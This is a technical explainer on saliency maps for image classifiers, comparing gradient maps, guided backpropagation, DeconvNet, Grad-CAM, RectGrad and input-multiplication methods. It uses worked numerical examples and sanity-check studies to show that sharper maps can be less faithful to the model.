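# Sharper but Less Faithful Saliency Maps: Guided Backpropagation, Image Priors and the Tests of Both

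## What a saliency map is, and why its appearance became a goal

A saliency map is an array the same size as a neural network's input that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap in which brighter pixels supposedly mattered more. People use these maps to check, for example, whether a classifier recognised a bird by its beak or by the branch under it. The simplest maps look grainy. Later techniques produced much cleaner maps, but some of these turned out to depend less on the network.

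### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes in the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel and outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. A last step turns the scores into probabilities. Saliency methods mostly work on the score, because the probability of "bird" can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

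Many layers lie between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative result with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with a positive result is called active. Between some of these layers, a max-pooling layer shrinks the array by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

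Backpropagation runs through these layers in reverse and uses the chain rule to compute how much the output would change if each earlier value changed slightly. Each kind of layer has its own backward rule. A convolution sends the signal back through the same weights, flipped. A ReLU passes the signal unchanged if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. Max-pooling sends each block's whole signal to the largest value in that block and nothing to the others. Training uses this procedure to adjust the weights, but a saliency method can leave the weights as they are and carry the signal back to the pixels.

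The gradient map contains the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input. For a model with only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, these derivatives are w₁ and w₂, so the map is (w₁, w₂). With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −0.5, raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by one unit lowers it by 0.5. If the weights change, the map changes with them, which is why Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to illustrate sensitivity to a model's parameters. Because the map measures sensitivity and leaves out the size of the inputs, x₁ still scores 3 when it is zero and adds nothing to the output.

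A deep network is not linear, so no single set of weights describes it everywhere. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated the class score S near one particular image I₀ by a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image, taken at I₀. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and w plays the role that (w₁, w₂) played above. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, so they took the largest in absolute value:

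M(i, j) = max over colour channels k of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, k)|

One backward pass yields the whole map. It needs no annotation beyond the class labels that trained the network.

### Why the picture comes out speckled

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw saliency maps as tending to be noisy. A single ReLU shows part of the reason. Take f = max(0, x₁ − x₂). At x = (0.51, 0.50), the unit is active and the gradient is (1, −1). At x = (0.49, 0.50), a change too small to see in a photograph, the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). A deep network contains a very large number of ReLUs, and neighbouring pixels feed different combinations of them.

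Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed this in a trained classifier. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction and recorded the derivative for one pixel along the way. The derivative swung sharply, even though the images at the two ends looked identical and every image between them kept its correct label. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proved a theorem about untrained networks. In a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers above the unit in question, so ten layers bring it below a thousandth. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when the network also normalises its activations. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training, so the theorem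 explains a tendency but cannot by itself account for the grain in a trained model's map.

Taking a derivative also magnifies small, fast wiggles. Suppose the score as a function of one pixel were sin(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x). The ripple is a hundredth as high as the main wave, but in the derivative, cos(x) + 10 cos(1000x), it is ten times as high. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves in general that the gradient amplifies a function's high-frequency components in proportion to their frequency.

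Max-pooling also leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, because it returns the signal to only one position per block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a jump in high-frequency content at the max-pooling steps of ResNet50, a standard network. The jump also appeared in an untrained copy, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling markedly reduced it. At least some of the speckle therefore comes from the architecture and would appear whatever the network had learned.

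Researchers differ on whether this grain is noise. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The prediction was almost as good as with the full gradient, and clearly better than with a shuffled or blank one, which suggests that much of the grain can be removed without great loss. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that were identical except for how smooth their ReLUs were. On four image datasets or resolutions, the gradient maps grew grainier as the units approached the standard ReLU. They argue that the grain reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, and that a method that smooths the map afterwards describes a smoother substitute for the network.

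In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced a 10 by 10 corner of every training image with random values, trained a classifier, and found that its gradient maps were nonzero in the corner. The corner carried no information about the label, so they concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful. But the experiment doesn't show that these maps were wrong, because a classifier can respond slightly to pixels that are useless for its task. If this one did, the nonzero gradients describe the model correctly, and the fault lies with the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or the limits of the method.

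### Clear, on the object, or true to the model

While that question stayed open, people judged maps by eye. Simonyan and colleagues had expected the highest-scoring pixels to coincide with the object, and they tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their maps, combined with a colour-based segmentation step, gave an error rate of 46.4% using a network trained without object positions. The winning entry, which was trained with them, reached 29.9%. The maps' result was respectable for a by-product, and it made overlap with the object a natural test of a map's quality.

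Four years later Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that saliency maps had no ground truth, so they followed earlier work and inspected them for visual coherence, meaning that the highlights should fall on the object and not the background. They also checked whether maps for two classes in the same picture differed. Guided backpropagation, which changes the backward rule at each ReLU, gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but seemed the weakest at telling the two classes apart. Display choices also affected how the maps looked. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, taking absolute values gave clearer pictures. If the most extreme scores were not capped, at about the 99th percentile, a map could come out almost entirely black.

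A reader may want three different things from a map, and a single look at a heatmap runs them together:

- *Clarity*: the map has clean shapes and little speckle.
- *Localization*: the high scores fall on the object, or on the tumour, or on whatever region a person has marked.
- *Fidelity*: the map reflects what the model computes, so that a model computing something else would get a different map.

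Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a similar distinction for language models between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Clarity and localization both make a saliency map more plausible. They argued against using human judgement to assess faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies, and the fidelity of a saliency map is likewise a matter of degree.

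A map can have the first two properties without the third. The easiest way to make such a map is with an edge filter, a fixed operation that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. The Laplace filter multiplies each pixel by 4 and subtracts the four neighbours above, below, left and right. Where brightness is uniform, the result is zero. An image of vertical stripes might have a dark background of brightness 10 and a bright object of brightness 80 in columns 4 to 6. Each pixel equals the neighbours above and below it, so the filter reduces to twice the pixel minus its left and right neighbours. In column 4 that is 160 − 10 − 80 = 70, and in column 3 it is 20 − 10 − 80 = −70.

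| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Laplace filter | 0 | 0 | −70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | −70 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive values only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient map of S = 0.1 × column 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row of numbers would make an attractive saliency map because it has no speckle and all of its weight lies on the object. If the classifier's score is a tenth of the brightness in column 1, a patch of background that happened to go with the label in training, the gradient map correctly puts its whole weight there, off the object. If the classifier uses column 9 instead, the gradient map changes but the filtered map stays the same. Sobel filters, also common, estimate the slope of the brightness in two directions and don't depend on the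 model either. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiments are described later, noticed that the output of some saliency methods looks strikingly like that of an edge filter.

On real data too, maps can localize better without becoming consistently more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a brain-tumour classifier, one with an extra term that rewards consistent maps when the image is flipped or cropped. With that term, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total weight inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. On three faithfulness tests, which delete or restore pixels and measure how the output changes, the maps did better on one, worse on another and tied on the third. The study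 covers one dataset and one random seed, and it compares two models rather than two ways of drawing a map, so it is more an illustration than a measurement of how often this happens. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the same kind of gap for models trained to produce better-placed explanations. Models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on a shortcut, and models that relied less on it did not always have more plausible maps.

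### Measuring how alike two maps are

If fidelity means that the map changes when the model does, testing it requires comparing maps. Comparing them by eye brings back the problem of judging maps by their appearance. Several numerical measures are in use, but each discards some information about the maps.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation, signed | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive | The size of the scores, and where the pixels lie relative to each other |
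| Spearman rank correlation, absolute values | The order of the pixels by strength alone | All of the above, and whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the two maps, treated as long lists of numbers | Overall scale and spatial arrangement; a few very large scores can decide the result |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Mean, contrast and pattern inside small windows, averaged over the map | Structure larger than the window |
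| Correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) | How strongly edges run in each direction within each cell of a grid | The exact position of an edge inside its cell, and usually which side of it is brighter |

The measured similarity of two saliency maps can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of their values. Suppose one map is (4, −3, 2, −1) and another is (4, 3, 2, 1). Their rank correlation is 1 if we use absolute values, but 0.4 if we keep the signs, and their signed cosine similarity is 0.33. Heatmaps of the absolute values would look identical, even though the maps differ on whether half the pixels raise or lower the score. SSIM can also overstate similarity because it counts two blank windows as a perfect match, so mostly empty maps can score well even when they highlight different pixels.

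Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random Gaussian noise to establish a baseline score for maps with nothing in common. Signed and unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation were all within 0.002 of zero. This baseline is less useful for judging two maps that both trace the outlines of the same photograph, because they can score high on SSIM or HOG even if the models behind them share nothing.

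Recent surveys describe a modest role for this whole family of methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider input attribution useful for triage, debugging and first audits, but insufficient alone for explaining the internal computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report them with the heatmap.

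Sharpening a saliency map introduces assumptions, either by changing the backpropagation rule or by using edges and regions from the photograph. This raises the questions of how much the sharpened map still depends on the model and whether the added clarity reflects information about the network or about the photograph.

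## How changed gradient rules produce sharper maps

The best-known way to sharpen a gradient map is to change only the rule for which signals pass back through each ReLU. The weights, convolutions and class score stay the same. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both work this way, and both produce much cleaner maps than the gradient does. However, they no longer compute the derivative of the class score, so the linear approximation that justified the gradient map doesn't justify theirs.

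### Three rules for one ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU and a = max(0, z) its output. During the backward pass, the ReLU receives a signal R from the layers above and passes a signal R′ to the layers below. In ordinary backpropagation, R is the derivative of the score with respect to a, so a positive R means the score would rise if this unit were more active. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

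- Gradient: R′ = 1[z > 0] · R
- DeconvNet: R′ = 1[R > 0] · R
- Guided backpropagation: R′ = 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

| Input z | Incoming signal R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet's rule applies a ReLU to the returning signal, max(0, R), so Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) call it the backward ReLU in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient's condition depends on the activations below, and therefore on the image, whereas DeconvNet's depends on the signal from above.

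Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit deep inside a network, not to explain a classifier's decision. They set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and sent the remaining one down to the pixels, running each layer in reverse. At a max-pooling layer, they put the signal back where the maximum had been, using recorded positions from the forward pass, called switches. Then they applied a ReLU, followed by the layer's own filters, flipped. They used the ReLU because activations are never negative on the forward pass, so they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

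In one case, the projections showed that a set of units responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that most excited those units seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over images and found that activity fell sharply when the square covered the region in the projection. This supports the location of the projected pattern but doesn't test the fine lines within it.

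Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max-pooling, so there were no switches for DeconvNet to use. DeconvNet still gave usable pictures of the first three layers, but it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. They reasoned that a unit high in the network responds to many different patterns, so the backward pass needs information about the particular image. The pattern of active ReLUs carries that information, so they added the gradient's condition to DeconvNet's.

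To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. On a second network, trained with max-pooling from the start, guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. The researchers judged the pictures by eye. They wanted a sharp picture of what excites a unit and did not check whether the pictures for two classes differed. They also said that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

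Guided maps look sharper partly because negative signals are discarded and so no longer cancel positive ones. Suppose each of two neighbouring pixels receives signals from two active units, all with a weight of 1. The signals are 5 and −5 at the first pixel, and 5 and −1 at the second. The gradient map gives the pixels values of 0 and 4, which looks like speckle. The guided map gives both pixels a value of 5, which makes the region smooth but hides the fact that the negative signal was five times stronger at the first pixel.

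### What happens to the class

A network small enough to work by hand shows how this can erase the difference between two classes. It has two input pixels, x = (2, 1), and three hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The inputs to the units are 2, 1 and −1, so h₃ is inactive. The class scores are

A = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃  
B = 3h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

The signals arriving at the units are therefore (1, −2, 1) for class A and (3, −1, 2) for class B. Each method applies its rule at the ReLUs, multiplies the remaining signals by the units' weights, and sums the products at each pixel.

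| Method | Signals let through, class A | Map for A | Signals let through, class B | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 0) | (1, −2) | (3, −1, 0) | (3, −1) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |

The gradient maps are correct by definition. For example, raising x₂ by a small amount lowers A's score by twice as much. DeconvNet gives x₂ a positive score for class A because it blocks the negative signal at h₂ and lets a signal through at h₃, which was off and contributed nothing. The signal through h₃ also cancels the one through h₁, so x₁ gets zero even though it is the only pixel that raises A's score.

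Guided backpropagation avoids the error at h₃, but its two maps differ only in scale. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which makes both maps (1, 0). The gradient maps still differ after each is divided by its largest absolute value, becoming (0.5, −1) and (1, −0.33). The size of x₂'s negative gradient relative to x₁'s positive gradient distinguishes the classes, but guided backpropagation removes the negative part.

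Guided maps can still distinguish classes that draw positive evidence from different active units. If class A had weighted h₁ and h₂ by 1 and 2, its guided map would have been (1, 2), which can't be rescaled to (1, 0). But when Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 16 weight layers, on a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly from one class score to another, while the DeconvNet and guided maps stayed almost the same. They also proved that in a random network with enough filters, the guided map approaches a copy of the input image, whatever the class.

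Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tiled four photographs of different classes into one image and drew maps for a single class. They added noise to the image many times and kept only the pixels whose rank stayed stable. On ResNet-18, the guided backpropagation maps seemed mainly to mark edges, whichever photograph showed the class. On two larger ResNets, guided backpropagation was among the best methods at picking the right photograph, but almost no pixels were stable enough to count. Its sensitivity to class may therefore vary with the network, so results from VGG-16 alone are not enough to judge it.

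According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), DeconvNet and guided backpropagation cannot identify negative influence on the output. Their maps can still contain negative numbers, though, because the first convolution has negative weights and there is no further ReLU between it and the pixels. The methods also miss some positive influence, when a pixel supports a class by suppressing evidence against it. For example, suppose the score is S = −h, where h = max(0, 3 − x), and x = 1. Raising x lowers h and so raises S, and the gradient is 1. But the signal arriving at h is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives the pixel a value of 0.

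Maps labelled "guided backpropagation" don't always come from the same calculation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests two versions, one that applies the rule at every ReLU and one that applies it only at ReLUs in the convolutional layers. The restricted version lets negative signals pass through the fully connected layers at the top, where every unit takes input from the whole layer below, and blocks them only in the convolutional layers. The paper also notes that other researchers reinvented guided backpropagation under the name DeSaliNet.

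### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical in a photograph of a cat and a dog. To add the missing class information, they multiplied the guided map by a separate, class-specific heatmap.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Each filter in that layer produces an array called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Write Fₖ for the k-th feature map, Z for its number of positions, and S for the class score. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its derivatives:

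αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over positions (i, j) of ∂S / ∂Fₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU( Σ over k of αₖ Fₖ )

The derivatives here are true gradients. The method applies the ReLU only once, at the end, after combining positive and negative evidence, so a feature that counts against the class can still lower the map's values. Selvaraju and colleagues kept this ReLU because without it the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

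Grad-CAM maps are coarse, at only 14 by 14 for VGG-16. Using finer feature maps from an earlier layer doesn't solve this, because Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets the maps became much worse at separating classes towards the earlier layers. They therefore used interpolation to enlarge the coarse map to the size of the image, then multiplied it pixel by pixel by a guided backpropagation map to produce Guided Grad-CAM. DeconvNet maps gave similar results, but they chose guided backpropagation because its maps had fewer artifacts and were generally less noisy.

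A row of eight pixels shows what each of the two factors contributes. A cat fills pixels 1 to 4 and a dog fills pixels 5 to 8. The last convolutional layer has two positions and two feature maps, F₁ = (4, 0), which responds to cats, and F₂ = (0, 4), which responds to dogs. For "cat" the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is (2, −2). Grad-CAM sets the negative value to zero, which gives (2, 0). For "dog" the weights are reversed and Grad-CAM gives (0, 2). For simplicity, the table copies each coarse value to four pixels without interpolating and uses the same guided map for both classes.

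| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, either class | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, cat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, cat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The cat row and the dog row differ only because of Grad-CAM. The guided map is the same for both, and it supplies all the detail inside the cat, where pixels 2 and 4 score and pixels 1 and 3 don't. If Grad-CAM marked the same four pixels for "tiger cat" and "Persian cat", the two products would be identical and couldn't show why the network preferred one to the other.

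The guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same, which weakens one of the original arguments for Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" brings out the cat's stripes, and took this as showing a feature that matters for that variety of cat. The stripes may well matter, but they were presumably in the guided backpropagation map for "boxer" too, and Grad-CAM merely selected the part of the picture that contained them. Grad-CAM has better support as an indicator of where the object is. In an object-location test on ImageNet with VGG-16, which did not involve guided backpropagation, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes drawn from gradient maps.

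### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues, who had found nonzero gradients in an uninformative corner of their training images, proposed a cure as well as a diagnosis. In their view, a network doesn't filter out irrelevant features on the way up. Any unit with a positive input lets its signal back through, however little it matters, and these small signals grow as the backward pass multiplies them layer after layer. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, scores each unit by its activation times the incoming signal and blocks every unit whose score is not above a threshold τ:

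R′ = 1[a · R > τ] · R

At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the remaining signal by the input and sets negative products to zero.

Kim and colleagues justified the score with a small model, f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, at activations (3, 2, 1, 0). Keeping the largest activation would select a₁, which adds only 3 to the output, while keeping the largest derivative would select a₄, which adds nothing because its activation is zero. The contributions, activation times derivative, are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad selects a₂. The contribution from a₃ is the largest in magnitude, but Kim and colleagues deliberately discarded it because it is negative and they wanted evidence in favour of the predicted class.

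Guided backpropagation is a special case of this rule. A ReLU's output a is never negative, so a · R > 0 holds exactly when the unit was active and R is positive, which are the two conditions of the guided rule. RectGrad with τ = 0 therefore equals guided backpropagation times the input, provided one also sets the negative scores to zero at the end. If one adds a tiny positive number to every a, RectGrad instead equals DeconvNet times the input, by the same argument.

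In practice, Kim and colleagues set τ in each layer at a chosen percentile of the unit scores, which makes the special case common. Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so most scores are zero too, and any percentile from about the 20th to the 80th gives a τ of roughly zero. Over that range, the maps for ImageNet photographs barely changed and resembled guided backpropagation times the input. For a picture of a butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 left the butterfly with some flowers or grass, and above 95 the map shrank to the spots on its wings. They used the 98th percentile in their visual comparisons with other methods. How much of the picture a user sees therefore depends on a percentile that the network doesn't determine.

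On 100 images with hand-drawn object outlines, RectGrad put less weight on the background than the other methods did, and its maps varied less from pixel to pixel. A method that blocks most units will tend to do well on both measures. Kim and colleagues allowed for this by cutting the competing maps down to a similar number of nonzero pixels, and RectGrad still did better. They also repeated their corner experiment with one fixed random patch for every image. A version of RectGrad that also changed the max-pooling rule put the least weight on the patch, and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, performed similarly. The objection to the first corner experiment applies here too, since the network may really respond to the patch, so the results show only that RectGrad removes what its makers regard as noise.

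They also reported that RectGrad overcomes guided backpropagation's insensitivity to class. When they altered images imperceptibly to change the network's prediction, RectGrad's maps often changed a great deal, although for some images they hardly changed. RectGrad doesn't help in the three-unit network above. The unit scores are (2, −2, 0) for class A and (6, −1, 0) for class B, so a threshold τ of zero keeps only h₁ in both cases. The maps are (2, 0) and (6, 0), which are the same after rescaling, and a higher threshold can only remove h₁ as well. Raising τ can sharpen a difference between classes whose positive evidence comes from different units, but it cannot restore the negative evidence.

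### Networks without ReLUs

All of these rules assume that a unit is either on or off, but many newer networks have no such units. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. These include GELU, which the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use, and SiLU (also called Swish), which EfficientNet uses. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, lets them exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and applies GELU inside each block.

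*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) defines GELU as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *DAVE* (2026) treats Φ(z) as a smooth gate, which SiLU replaces with the sigmoid function. An input of −1 gives an output of about −0.16, which is neither zero nor positive. The slope there is about −0.08, so a positive signal from the layer above becomes a smaller negative one below. Checking the sign of the signal before applying the derivative can therefore give a different result from checking it afterwards, unlike with a ReLU, so the guided rule has several possible versions for GELU.

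| Input z | Incoming signal R | Ordinary GELU gradient | Pass R only if z > 0 and R > 0 | Apply the GELU derivative, then set negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 | −3 | −3.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Springenberg and colleagues gave their formula for ReLUs only, so it gives no basis for choosing between the last two columns. Neither column covers the attention step, which is also nonlinear. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses another backward rule for GELU, which multiplies the signal by Φ(z/T), where T controls how soft the gate is. That rule contains no backward ReLU, so negative signals pass through, and it is better seen as a separate method than as guided backpropagation for smooth units.

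Common software mostly keeps the ordinary gradient for smooth activations. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, changes the backward step only at ReLU modules. If a network's activations are all GELUs, its GuidedBackprop function returns the ordinary gradient. The function still displays its usual message about setting hooks on ReLU activations, so a user may not notice. Captum's documentation includes a warning that the function also skips ReLUs written as function calls instead of modules. In MobileNetV4, which mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks, the code would change the backward step only for the ReLUs.

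Captum's *Guided GradCAM* has the same problem because it multiplies a guided map by an upsampled Grad-CAM map. On an EfficientNet with SiLU modules, the guided map would again be the plain gradient, so the speckle and the negative evidence would return.

Other packages behave similarly by default. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists its guided rule as a rule for ReLU activations, and Zennit leaves the gradient unchanged at any layer without an applicable rule. tf-keras-vis' *Source code for tf_keras_vis.utils.model_modifiers* also changes only ReLUs unless the user adds other activations to a list. If the user adds GELU, the code passes the signal only where both z and R are positive, as in the fourth column of the table, and omits the GELU derivative. The tf-keras-vis documentation warns that guided backpropagation may not work well as an explanation of a model.

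Published results for guided backpropagation on transformers are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which rule was used. Anani and colleagues included the method in their tests of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. They explained how they rearranged the patches into a grid for maps at the final layer, but not what they did at the GELUs. If their code changed only ReLUs, the guided results for that network are the same as the gradient results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including the gradient and Grad-CAM but not guided backpropagation, on eight convolutional and transformer networks. It found that rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers, and that Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ did poorly on networks with linear attention, which needs less computation.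 Even where a sharpened map can still take its class information from Grad-CAM, that information may be less reliable than it was in VGG-16.

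## How the image itself is used to sharpen a map

DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad clean up a map by changing the backward pass. Several other popular techniques use an image prior, which is information from the input image alone, such as its brightness, regions or edges. They multiply, average or filter the model's scores with this prior. Most of them start from true gradients or from Grad-CAM, so the result still depends partly on the model, to a degree that varies with where in the computation the image is used.

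### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

Mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For the linear model f = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ at x = (0, 4), the gradient map is (3, −0.5), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, −2). These products, unlike the gradient, show what each input adds to the current output. In this model they sum exactly to the output, so there is a good reason to multiply besides how the map looks.

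In a deep network the product can miss a contribution because the score has levelled off. If S = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is 0 and so is the product, although the input has raised the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline image x̄, typically black, to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has moved:

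IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Both formulas contain a factor that does not depend on the model. If xᵢ is zero, gradient times input gives the pixel zero whatever the gradient is, and integrated gradients does the same to any pixel that equals the baseline. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves out the centre of the beetle and highlights bright background pixels. Preprocessing can change which shade disappears. If the software rescales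 brightness to run from −1 to 1, gradient times input gives zero to mid-grey pixels instead of black ones.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of the product of a saliency map and its image comes from the image by removing the model altogether. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by two random vectors separately and measured how similar the two products were. The image dominated, and the products stayed similar even when the random vectors differed drastically.

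| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| First random vector | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Second random vector | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Image × first vector | 0 | 0 | 6 | −12 | 1 | 0 |
| Image × second vector | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

A heatmap of absolute values would show the same bright object at pixels 3 and 4 in both cases and hide the sign differences at pixels 4 and 5. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods of this kind could mostly return the input wherever the gradients look noisy. A trained network's gradient is not a random vector, so the experiment shows what the multiplication can do in the worst case but not how much it does in a given network.

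Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect in a real classifier, an Inception network. They replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and computed integrated gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half as high as with it. The rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random, so the factor preserved the map's appearance but not the order of its scores. The study used only about ten images, but it isolates the effect of the multiplication better than a comparison of two methods would. In a text classifier the factor made little difference, because a word's score is summed over many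 dimensions, and the positive and negative values tend to cancel.

The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, which have a black background. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a gradient-times-input map in which a 3 is still visible even though the network was trained on random labels. The paper's own method keeps the multiplication but makes the classes compete for each pixel, so a pixel can lose its score if it supports another class more strongly. Most of the digit then disappears. A map can therefore use the multiplication and still depend on the model, provided the model also affects which pixels drop to zero.

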